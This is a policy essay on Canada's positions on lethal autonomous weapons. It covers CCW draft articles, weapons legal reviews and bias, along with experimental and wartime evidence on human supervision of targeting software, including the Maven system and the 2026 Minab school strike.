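The neighbour could learn about the change before September only from the published policy, the chip or the contact channel. The chip does not exist yet, and the contact channel helps only if the neighbour knows what to ask. That leaves the policy, whose usefulness depends largely on its wording. If the country had promised that an operator would approve every strike, it would have to change the promise in May or break it. If it had promised only "appropriate human involvement", as Canada does, it could install the update without changing its policy.

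A dishonest country could evade most of the measures in the table. It could leave its old policy in place, give a false answer over the contact channel and switch off the markings. It would have more trouble hiding how the munitions behaved at the border, or the remains of a munition that had attacked if investigators reached them in time.

With early knowledge, the neighbour could move its launchers away from the border, warn its crews, or ask for talks before the exercise. It could also write the same update for its own munitions. Transparency reduces the risk of surprise, but it can also lead other states to copy the practice it reveals, unless governments have agreed on some limit.

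### Objections and replies

The usual objection is the need for secrecy. CNAS (2022) notes that openness that might reassure a rival can also reveal weaknesses in one's own forces. In the example, if the country published which launchers its software recognises, the neighbour would know what to disguise. Supporters reply that governments can publish procedures and keep technical details secret. This works for legal reviews and for a rule on who approves strikes, since neither requires a list of targets. It works poorly for software inspections, because inspectors need to see those details.

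Commercial rights cause a related problem. Private companies now lead much of the development of AI, and a defence ministry may not own the code in a weapon it has bought. Aarne and Petrie note that manufacturers often build security features into proprietary designs, so governments could not easily make other firms copy them. They propose using openly published designs, which rival states could also examine more easily. For existing weapons, a ministry could write a right of disclosure into its contracts. Most of the measures need no code, and companies do not always resist common rules. When government talks on space security stalled, commercial satellite operators started to define good practice themselves to protect their investments.

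The objection about unverifiable claims is harder to answer. A second Lawfare article points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence. The Soviet biological declarations are a bad precedent. Supporters can reply, as the same article does, that lying is easier still when there are no rules to cite against the liar. Puscas adds that voluntary practices create expectations, and that governments have reacted sternly when a state suddenly abandoned such a practice. But governments can react only to what they notice, which is a good reason to start with rules on behaviour, such as staying out of excluded areas and never shooting first, because other states can see for themselves whether a drone has broken them.

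A formal right to inspect would not necessarily solve the problem either. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but none had taken place by 2021. Uppsala University (2026) found that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries could lose everything if cheating went undetected and had no other way to detect it. Governments may not yet see a rival's software updates as that serious a threat.

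Many governments suspected that confidence-building would delay binding rules. Pakistan argued in 2023 that such measures make sense alongside binding rules but cannot replace them. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had said in 2022 that the measures should not substitute for a treaty. Türkiye wanted to prioritize them and proceed step by step. Britain said that they did not rule out a treaty and that states would need them to put one into practice. Uppsala University preferred that a coalition of willing states set a deadline and vote on a treaty rather than wait for the CCW to reach consensus.

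The critics' concern about time is reasonable, because the GGE meets for only ten days a year and a long negotiation over a code of conduct would use up days that could go to a treaty. But up to 2024, the group had spent so little time on the content of these measures that they can hardly have caused much of the delay. Fujimoto and Benz offer a more practical reason to pursue them: governments are still working out what they want from military AI, so it may be too early for formal arms control.

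## 2022 to 2025: Canada's case for rules built on existing law

Governments that considered a treaty premature could still write down how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and Canada tried to do so with five partners. In *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed 36 paragraphs that the CCW's parties could adopt without negotiating a protocol. By March 2023 the six governments had reworked much of this text into seven draft articles, which resemble a treaty but would create no legal obligations.

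### The 2022 principles

The principles mainly concern weapons whose software selects and engages targets with lethal force, without the operator choosing a specific target before activating the weapon. A radar-seeking munition fits this description, but a drone whose crew chooses each target does not.

Under the principles, states must never use such a weapon if it is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or is otherwise incapable of lawful use. To keep states from developing weapons like these, the sponsors added rules against designing a weapon to attack civilians or to cause civilian harm that would "invariably" be excessive. The rules also prohibit designing its autonomous functions for attacks that would fall outside the responsibility of the human command using the weapon.

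Much of the remaining text lists good practices, such as testing weapons in realistic conditions, protecting them from hacking, training operators and investigating possible violations. One of the more useful provisions requires a legal review when a modification significantly changes how a state uses an existing weapon. An update that lets a loitering munition attack without an operator's approval would clearly require a review. A state could dispute whether smaller changes, such as adding a vehicle to the list of targets, require one.

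The sponsors noted the source of most paragraphs, usually an earlier GGE report. They left out the GGE's 2019 conclusion that human judgement is essential to lawful use, but kept a nearby one that people must make "certain judgements in good faith". They also left out Canada's own phrase, "appropriate human involvement". A joint text by six governments requires some compromise on wording, but Canada had treated this phrase as the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

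On transparency, the parties would state that they intend to share their policies and experience voluntarily, as far as national security and commercial secrecy allow. The sponsors proposed no format, timetable or procedure for asking questions, although Canada had complained in 2010 that the biological weapons system had no such procedure.

### Seven draft articles

The *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) have the same six sponsors. Each of the first six articles starts from a rule or duty that states already accept and adds measures to implement it.

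| Article | Main content | What it adds to the general rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons incapable of lawful use | No weapon designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive harm, or to make attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible | Testing, legal review and possible safeguards during development |
| 2. Basic principles | People must rely on autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence | Three factors: expected performance, alternatives and urgency |
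| 3. Distinction | Commanders must intend to strike military objectives, or to keep the enemy out of a location that is one | The weapon must be reliable enough in the circumstances |
| 4. Proportionality | No attack if the commander expects excessive civilian harm | Six kinds of information to consider |
| 5. Precautions | Commanders and planners assess what is feasible | Examples such as changing the time or place, giving warnings and monitoring the weapon |
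| 6. Accountability | States train personnel, investigate incidents and discipline offenders | Understandable controls and written guidance |
| 7. Legal status | The articles create no new obligation and excuse nobody from an old one | Nothing |

Article 1 has the most practical detail for engineers. They should consider limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, for instance by making a munition destroy or deactivate itself. But the article does not require any of these limits, so a state could consider a time limit, decide against it and still comply.

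Article 2 improves on the list of factors in Canada's 2021 commentary because it makes fairly clear whether each factor makes relying on the software easier or harder to justify. A sailor who leaves a missile defence gun in automatic mode has an urgent reason and no good alternative. An officer who sends a munition to search a province for a week probably has time to do something else, so relying on the software is harder to justify. The article doesn't specify how much justification is enough, but a lawyer could at least use it to compare the two cases.

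The prohibitions are narrow. A weapon that caused excessive harm in nine out of ten attacks would not do so "invariably", so this clause of Article 1 would not prohibit its design. Those nine attacks would still break the proportionality rule if the commander expected that harm, but the state would already own the weapon by then.

The clause on responsibility has a different problem. Canada has said that commanders are accountable for every use of force under their command, whether by a subordinate or a machine. If that is always true, no weapon can make an attack for which nobody is responsible, so the clause prohibits nothing. The clause can prohibit a weapon only if responsibility depends on what a commander could reasonably foresee and control. Heyns had raised this issue in 2013, and the sponsors left it open.

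The sponsors also wrote that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution if it would spare civilians. This follows from the general rule, since a more accurate weapon may be the safer choice. The same reasoning also supports buying such weapons, so campaigners were unlikely to welcome it in a text about restrictions.

Article 36 (2023) criticised the definition in the draft articles, which covers weapons that engage targets "with lethal force". The group pointed out that lethality is a possible outcome of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The same munition might kill a radar crew or destroy an unattended radar.

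In a submission to the UN Secretary-General explaining the proposal, the United States argued that IHL already provides the prohibitions and regulations that apply to LAWS in armed conflict, and that states should now spell out how to implement them. More governments accepted this approach over time. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists ten sponsors for the draft articles. For the 2025 revision, CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.7, Reaching Critical Will lists eleven: the original six plus Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Four of the newcomers border Russia and may be reluctant to accept new limits on weapons they might need against a larger army.

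### What Canada told the Secretary-General in 2024

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, which asked governments for their views on LAWS. Canada's reply, *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is its clearest account of how human involvement, legal reviews and a possible treaty fit together.

Canada again wrote that "involvement" covers both human judgement and human control. It proposed that states next agree on how much involvement the law requires, so that they could distinguish fully autonomous weapons from lawful ones. It said it secures this involvement "first through its national legal reviews" and then by complying with IHL for as long as the weapon is in service. It also suggested that states examine how legal reviews relate to human involvement, which implies that the relationship was not yet clear.

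Canada then set two conditions: a weapon must be trustworthy enough that its unpredictability is "sufficiently low", and the armed forces must be able to reduce the remaining risks with measures like those they use for conventional weapons. This is sensible because artillery shells also miss, and commanders allow for that by keeping them away from hospitals. But gunners know roughly how a shell's errors spread around the aiming point, while software may mistake a school bus for a missile launcher at any distance and in conditions that nobody tested.

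At least one major AI developer thought its own technology did not meet such a standard. In early 2026 The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that Anthropic considered even its most advanced systems not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Those systems are general-purpose models, so this does not rule out using simpler software in such weapons, such as a program that recognises one kind of radar signal.

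Canada listed four principles that it would support if all states agreed on them:

- States prohibit weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL.
- Weapons keep an appropriate level of human involvement.
- States update their policies, doctrine and procedures for new technology.
- States voluntarily exchange information on legal reviews and on the technology.

It called the sharing of good practices a "logical first step". That order may be right, because governments can describe their procedures before they agree on what the law requires. But sharing these descriptions would reveal their disagreement about the law and would not resolve it.

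Canada was more open to a treaty than some of its partners. It accepted that a binding instrument was one option, but said it was unclear what gaps a new treaty would fill. Australia did not support negotiating a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024).

Canada's own submission suggests an answer to its question. If states do not agree on how much human involvement IHL requires, the law is unclear on the point Canada considers decisive. A treaty could settle that point for the states that joined. States could also agree on an interpretation without a treaty, which is roughly the aim of the draft articles, but the articles do not mention human involvement and would not bind anyone.

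Canada's wording changed again in 2025. In October, the Government of Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025) to a General Assembly committee simply said that all weapons, including LAWS, must comply with IHL. In November, its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's annual meeting asked states to ensure "meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold IHL's principles. Canada had adopted the campaigners' phrase, but only for cases where the law requires such control, and under its approach the state that owns the weapon mostly decides which cases those are.

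### Bias in data and design

Canada has been more distinctive on bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some people or objects than on others. In 2024 it submitted a working paper, *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*, with Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. This group differed from Canada's partners on the draft articles, and Costa Rica, Mexico and Panama wanted a binding treaty.

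An average error rate can hide bias. Suppose software mistakes civilians for fighters 1% of the time on average. The rate could be 0.5% for the nine-tenths of civilians who resemble people in the training pictures and 5.5% for everyone else, so a civilian in the smaller group would face eleven times the risk of one in the larger group. A reviewer who sees only the average would miss this, so the armed forces need to test each group separately and give the reviewer the results.

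The weapon's operators can also introduce bias. Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, makes errors in the data more dangerous because the operator who is supposed to catch a mistake may approve it instead. The draft articles include reducing both kinds of bias among the safeguards engineers should consider.

In its 2024 submission, Canada called biases in development and programming, intended or not, a "primary concern". It linked them to its feminist foreign policy and to the UN's agenda on women, peace and security. Participants in a Canadian dialogue with Indigenous and civil society groups had worried about harm to women and children, and about weapons that might worsen existing power inequalities. Canada also thought resolution 78/241 should have gone further on algorithmic bias, including gender bias.

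This work had some influence, or at least other governments reached similar views. The GGE on LAWS's December *Rolling text* (2025) includes draft language on bias in data sets and on automation bias. But the legal side still needed work. UNODA's programme for the GGE's March 2025 session lists a SIPRI event on the subject. Its organisers wrote that the policy debate rarely considered bias in depth, and they wanted to know how bias affected compliance with IHL.

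Bias may be the best example of what Canada's approach can add. A weapon that regularly mistakes one group of civilians for fighters will break the rule of distinction, even though the rule does not mention training data. Engineers can look for the problem and often reduce it without a change in the law. But better data would not answer Heyns's moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

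### Appropriate care and the accountability group

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It is broader than the CCW talks because it covers all military AI, including targeting-support programs, but it is not binding. It lists ten measures for responsible use. By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024).

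The endorsing states set up three working groups, and Canada and Portugal took the lead of the one on accountability. Its task was to develop best practice for three of the measures:

- Personnel exercise "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy and use military AI.
- Defence personnel can understand and audit the methods, data and design behind a system.
- People who use a system, or approve its use, have enough training to know its limits and resist automation bias.

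The declaration leaves out both "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" because its drafters wanted wide support. West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, notes that "appropriate care" is not an established legal standard either. West reads it as requiring commanders and operators to make conscious decisions for the particular situation, informed by their training and by what they know about the system, the target, the surroundings and the law. An officer who launches a munition because a screen recommends it, without knowing what it can recognise, would not meet this requirement. West sets aside when in an attack a person must decide.

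West argues that existing law leaves no serious accountability gap. Commanders remain responsible for their forces and states for their armed forces, so states must ensure that a commander can fairly bear that responsibility. This requires predictable systems, trained personnel and discipline. If a commander cannot foresee what a robot will do, as Heyns feared, then under West's approach that is a reason not to deploy it. This is a good answer if armed forces follow it, but the declaration cannot compel them to. West wrote the paper to support the working group, and Canada's defence department partly funded it.

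The measure on auditing would do little for confidence between states. Under it, governments would make their systems transparent to their own relevant defence personnel, but not to other states or the public. This is still useful, because a ministry must be able to audit its own software before it can describe it honestly to anyone else. The working group could also have proposed that states publish a summary of what their auditors check.

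Canada has published few domestic rules for military AI. Its main joint manual on the law of armed conflict dates from 2001, and the armed forces still used it in 2024. Martin argued in 2026 that Canada had not enacted any meaningful domestic constraints on adopting military AI or developing autonomous weapons. The general law and the 2017 promise of human involvement still apply, but neither specifies how reliable target-recognition software must be. The armed forces are acquiring more AI, and The Logic has reported a deal between the companies Cohere and Thales to use Cohere's AI for the Canadian military.

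### What Canada publishes about its own reviews

Canada relies heavily on its legal reviews, so other governments have good reason to ask how the reviews work. The fullest public description of the procedure is about half a page in the Government of Canada's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law* (2024).

The office that wants to develop or buy a weapon requests a review in writing as early as possible. For a development or acquisition project, the deadline is the end of the options analysis phase, when officials are still comparing ways to meet a military need. The Office of the Judge Advocate General, which employs the armed forces' lawyers, then collects the information it considers necessary and gives an opinion on whether using the weapon would be lawful. It also gives opinions on modified weapons. Even if the lawyers approve a weapon, the government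 may restrict or reject it for policy reasons.

This procedure gives the lawyers some independence from the officers who want the weapon, because the Judge Advocate General answers to the defence minister and not to the head of the armed forces. An early review is also cheaper to act on, because the government has not yet signed a contract. But the software may not exist at the options stage, so an early opinion on an autonomous weapon can only be provisional. The report does not describe a later check on the finished product, although a modification can lead to a new opinion.

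The table compares the practices Canada recommended to others in 2022 with what it has published about its own reviews, including its 2021 commentary.

| Practice in the 2022 principles | Canada's public account |
|---|---|
| Review modifications that significantly change a weapon's use | Lawyers give opinions on modified weapons, but Canada does not explain which software updates count |
| Understand the weapon's capabilities, limits, planned uses and likely effects | Reviewers consider the designers' intentions, the development process and test results; Canada gives no standard for the tests |
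| Advise on practical measures to ensure lawful use | The armed forces may change a system or adopt particular procedures; Canada gives no example |
| Share policies and experience voluntarily | Canada considers the GGE a useful forum for this |

Canada therefore meets its own request for voluntary sharing, but that request is easy to meet. A foreign official could learn who requests a review and who responds, but not what would lead a Canadian lawyer to reject an autonomous weapon.

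National Defence may have more written guidance on weapons reviews than it has published. In September 2024, its deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant, received a directive on Article 36 reviews to sign, according to *Chief of the Defence Staff/Deputy Minister Directive for Article 36 Legal Review* (2024). That public entry gives the briefing note's title but not the directive's text. The Judge Advocate General's policy directives listed in the Government of Canada's *Legal Policies & Directives* cover subjects such as prosecutions and witness expenses, not weapons reviews. The government has been more willing to explain the subject in general terms. In the Canadian Army Podcast's *Weapons & the Law* (2026), a military lawyer discusses why some weapons are banned and why the legality of others depends on how soldiers use them.

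Some of Canada's partners have done more. SIPRI (2017) compiled the review procedures of nine countries, including Britain and the United States but not Canada, to encourage compliance and build confidence. The UK government (2016) published an account of its process and described a 2015 forum where states compared how they meet their Article 36 obligations. Australia held expert meetings on the review of autonomous weapons and reported on them to the GGE in 2024. None of this required a treaty or revealed how to defeat a particular weapon. Canada could make its call for sharing considerably more persuasive by publishing its directive with any sensitive passages removed.

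### What lawyers can settle before a weapon is used

Reviewers can settle some questions in advance. According to the ICRC, they first check whether a treaty or customary rule prohibits or restricts the particular weapon. They also consider the general rules that apply to all weapons. A munition that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or whose effects spread uncontrollably, is unlawful however good the commander's judgement. A review can also expose poor testing, missing controls or a target list that includes ambulances.

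But much of the danger depends on where a commander sends the weapon. In a hypothetical example, tests show that loitering munitions recognise 95% of missile launchers and mistake 1% of civilian lorries for launchers. The commander has enough munitions to attack everything the software identifies as a launcher.

| | Desert | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers present | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian lorries present | 10 | 1,000 |
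| Launchers attacked, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Lorries attacked, on average | 0.1 | 10 |
| Share of attacks aimed at lorries | About 1% | About 51% |

The software and its test results are the same in both columns. A reviewer who approved the munition because it makes only one mistake per hundred lorries would have approved a weapon that, over the motorway, attacks civilian lorries more often than launchers. Article 4 of the draft articles lists the presence of civilians, the number of military targets and the performance of the software among the things a commander should consider, and the table uses all three.

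A good review can help the commander do this. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that reviews should be a two-way process that also informs commanders about how to use complex technology lawfully. In the example, lawyers would give the commander the error rates and any restriction on where the munition may fly. The advice would go out of date if drivers left the motorway for desert tracks, or if the enemy disguised its launchers as lorries. Someone would have to notice the change and stop the attack, or the weapon's flight would have to be short enough that little could change.

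Reviews have another limit that better testing cannot remove. The ICRC points out that a reviewing authority applies the rules that bind its own state. If Canada and another country tested the same munition and got identical results, Canadian lawyers might reject it because it leaves too little human involvement, while the other country's lawyers might approve it because they do not believe the law contains such a requirement. Both reviews would be honest, and the countries would still disagree after exchanging their methods, although they would understand why.

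### Why critics want more specific rules

The ICRC (2026) worries that armed forces are loosening their limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they attack with them. It fears that this trend, together with weapons that operate in swarms and the use of AI in targeting, will erode the limits IHL already sets, and it wants binding prohibitions and restrictions.

Article 36 (2024) argued for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, set other prohibitions, and impose positive duties to keep meaningful human control. This proposal differs in kind from the draft articles because a commander could not satisfy the ban by showing that an attack on soldiers was accurate and proportionate.

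Supporters of existing law reply that new rules would not fix the main problem. The Canadian government wrote in its 2024 voluntary report that many violations happen because states fail to implement the rules, not because the rules are inadequate. This is plausible, and better training and investigations could prevent some unlawful attacks sooner than a treaty could.

But Canada has not always been satisfied with general rules. It joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions even though IHL already prohibited indiscriminate attacks. Canadian law now makes laying an anti-personnel mine a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $500,000, or both. A prosecutor does not need to prove that the mine was indiscriminate in the circumstances or that a civilian stepped on it. The law makes an exception for some joint operations with countries outside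 the treaty, so even a specific ban can leave room for military cooperation.

A ban on possession would be harder to enforce for autonomous munitions than for mines. A mine is a recognisable object, while an autonomous munition may differ from a supervised one only in its software. Rules about permitted targets might work better, because investigators can sometimes establish what a weapon hit.

In August 2026 the ICRC recommended two rules of this kind. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Existing law also allows attacks on enemy soldiers, and on ordinary objects that have become military objectives through their use, such as a civilian lorry carrying shells. The ICRC's rules would therefore go beyond existing law, and Canada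 could treat them as one answer to its question about what gap a treaty would fill.

The rules would have a military drawback, because a commander could not attack the lorry full of shells until a person had chosen it as the target, even if the software had identified it correctly. They would also make legal reviews more useful, because a lawyer could check the weapon's target list against the rules before anyone planned a mission.

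## 2022 to 2026: what war and experiments showed about human supervision

Legal reviewers finish most of their work before anyone uses a weapon. After that, a standard such as Canada's "appropriate human involvement" depends on whether the people who approve targets or watch the weapon do more than agree with a computer. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, warns that a person can take part in a decision without controlling it when the pace is too fast, the person cannot see the underlying data, or the institution rewards speed over checking.

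A supervisor needs at least five things: time to examine the target, some information from outside the system, knowledge of the mistakes the system makes, authority to refuse, and a way to stop the attack after approving it. Article 36 and the ICRC had named most of these conditions by 2019. Experiments and wars have since given some evidence of how often supervisors have them.

### What people do with a machine's advice

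Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer.

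Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched in about 20% of cases, those with a moderate background in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The differences are modest, though, and switching was sometimes right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so those who were guessing had good reason to take advice.

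*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to a robot's advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

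| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Formally, they made every decision to fire, but they changed most of the answers that random advice contradicted. When a plain machine gave its advice in a text box, participants still changed 65% of the answers it disputed, so the robot's friendly face was not the main reason they deferred to it.

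Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had to rely on their memory of a brief glimpse, while an analyst can usually look at the picture again. The result is therefore most relevant to supervisors who have little information of their own. Participants who stood by their answers had been more confident in them from the start, which suggests better evidence would help people resist bad advice.

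Soldiers may be better than the public at resisting wrong AI advice. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

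The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results, which is plausible but unproven. The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft in practice, although the gap in results remained after adjusting for this. They were also students earning bonus points on a course, so their results may not apply to tired officers under fire.

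The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds for the public, about as many as the easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, so it probably counts many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Asking people whether they defer to machines is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, no participant who had a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. But people can sincerely distrust a computer's morals and still accept a wrong label on a screen.

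### Weapons that identify or chase a target

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and identification systems made errors, and established practice favoured the automated settings. According to the British defence ministry's accident summary, the system mistook the Tornado for an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

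The crew had little time and no good independent way to check the identification, and their training had not prepared them for this kind of mistake. They had the authority to hold fire but little reason to think they should.

The main problem in Ukraine is that both sides jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, so manufacturers have added software for the final approach. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself even if the link fails. A person has still selected the target, so by the usual definitions this is a semi-autonomous weapon.

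Here the pilot has information and authority until the drone locks on, but cannot stop the attack if the link then fails. If soldiers surrender or an ambulance arrives in the last few seconds, nobody can call the drone off. The loss of control is more serious if the software can look for another target when it loses the first one, because then no person has chosen what the drone hits.

### Targets that software suggests

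In Gaza, the Israeli military used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets. *Signals in the Noise*, citing Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham, describes officers who approved a system's suggestions in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and neither examined nor understood how the system had classified the person. On this account, the officers had the formal power to reject a recommendation but lacked the time, information and understanding to assess it.

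Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 investigation by The Washington Post, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike. The remedy depends on which account is right. A slower process would help if reviewers had only seconds, but if commanders had set a low threshold for certainty, a reviewer could take an hour and still approve a target that another army would reject. Records of how long each review took and what evidence the reviewer opened could help settle the question.

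The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that it picks the unit best placed to attack and drafts options for the strike.

Maven's main benefit is speed. Before 2026, twenty people using it performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, according to Kahn and colleagues. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes on Iran, according to Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). But specialists cited in UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* put its accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts. If those figures still hold,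 careful review is especially important, but twenty people have far less time for it than 2,000 would.

Even correct software can leave a commander with too little information. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, but the detection did not show who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two farm workers on their way home, and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm. This account is largely Barakat's, and the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm.

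### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children among the dead, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The building had once belonged to a naval base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field, public entrances, and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and wrote a note. The strike's planners never saw the note because the computer systems were not connected.

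Officers were supposed to catch such errors by checking old target data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform displayed alerts to recheck outdated intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is compatible with the story of the lost note, since the planners may have known that the record was old without knowing that an analyst had already corrected it.

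Press reports disagree about how much AI was to blame for the school strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of the investigation, names Maven as the system involved. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

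Others put the blame mainly on people, as former military officials and others familiar with the campaign did in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with earlier American attacks in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting standards, because an image or an initial report is only the start of an investigation.

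These accounts overlap more than their headlines suggest. Most begin with an old record that nobody corrected. It remains unclear whether software made a correction less likely by speeding up everything around it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. Many teams would have shared the work, and planners had prepared some targets years earlier. The New York Times text carried by Oman Observer says that Claude does not directly create targets. But a faster process needs more people to check it, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that the defence secretary had sharply cut the Pentagon office for preventing accidental attacks on civilians.

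The information behind the Minab strike was clearly inadequate, and there was probably too little time to check it. If CNN's sources are right, the software did at least give a warning. It is less clear whether a junior officer who wanted to wait for a new image could have delayed the strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the case.

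The evidence that could answer these questions is still secret. CNN reported (via KEYT) that investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the delay on the need to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The public therefore has no official account of who approved the target, how long they looked at it, or what Maven showed them.

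The table sets out which conditions of control failed or held in each case.

| Case | What the machine did | Failed | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Misidentified friendly aircraft | Information and understanding; time was short | Authority to hold fire |
| Drones with lock-on, Ukraine | Steered to a target the pilot had chosen | Ability to stop, once the link was lost | Information and authority before lock-on |
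| Barisha, 2019 | Detected a vehicle | Information about the people inside, if Barakat's account is right | Authority to refuse |
| Gaza, in Abraham's account | Suggested people as targets | Time, information and understanding | Formal authority to refuse |
| Gaza, in Kahn and colleagues' account | Suggested people as targets | None clearly; the dispute is about the certainty commanders required | Probably time |
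| Minab, 2026 | Sped up targeting; exact role unpublished | Information, and probably time | Unknown |

### The case for relying on the machine

Human supervisors can also cause deaths by rejecting a correct answer from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. More human control would not have prevented the passengers' deaths, but the crew might have held fire if they had trusted the computer more.

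Machines also do not get tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their detection rate when they were alert, but people using it did not perform worse as they tired. Fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms, however, so a tired supervisor may be least likely to ask for a second look when one is needed.

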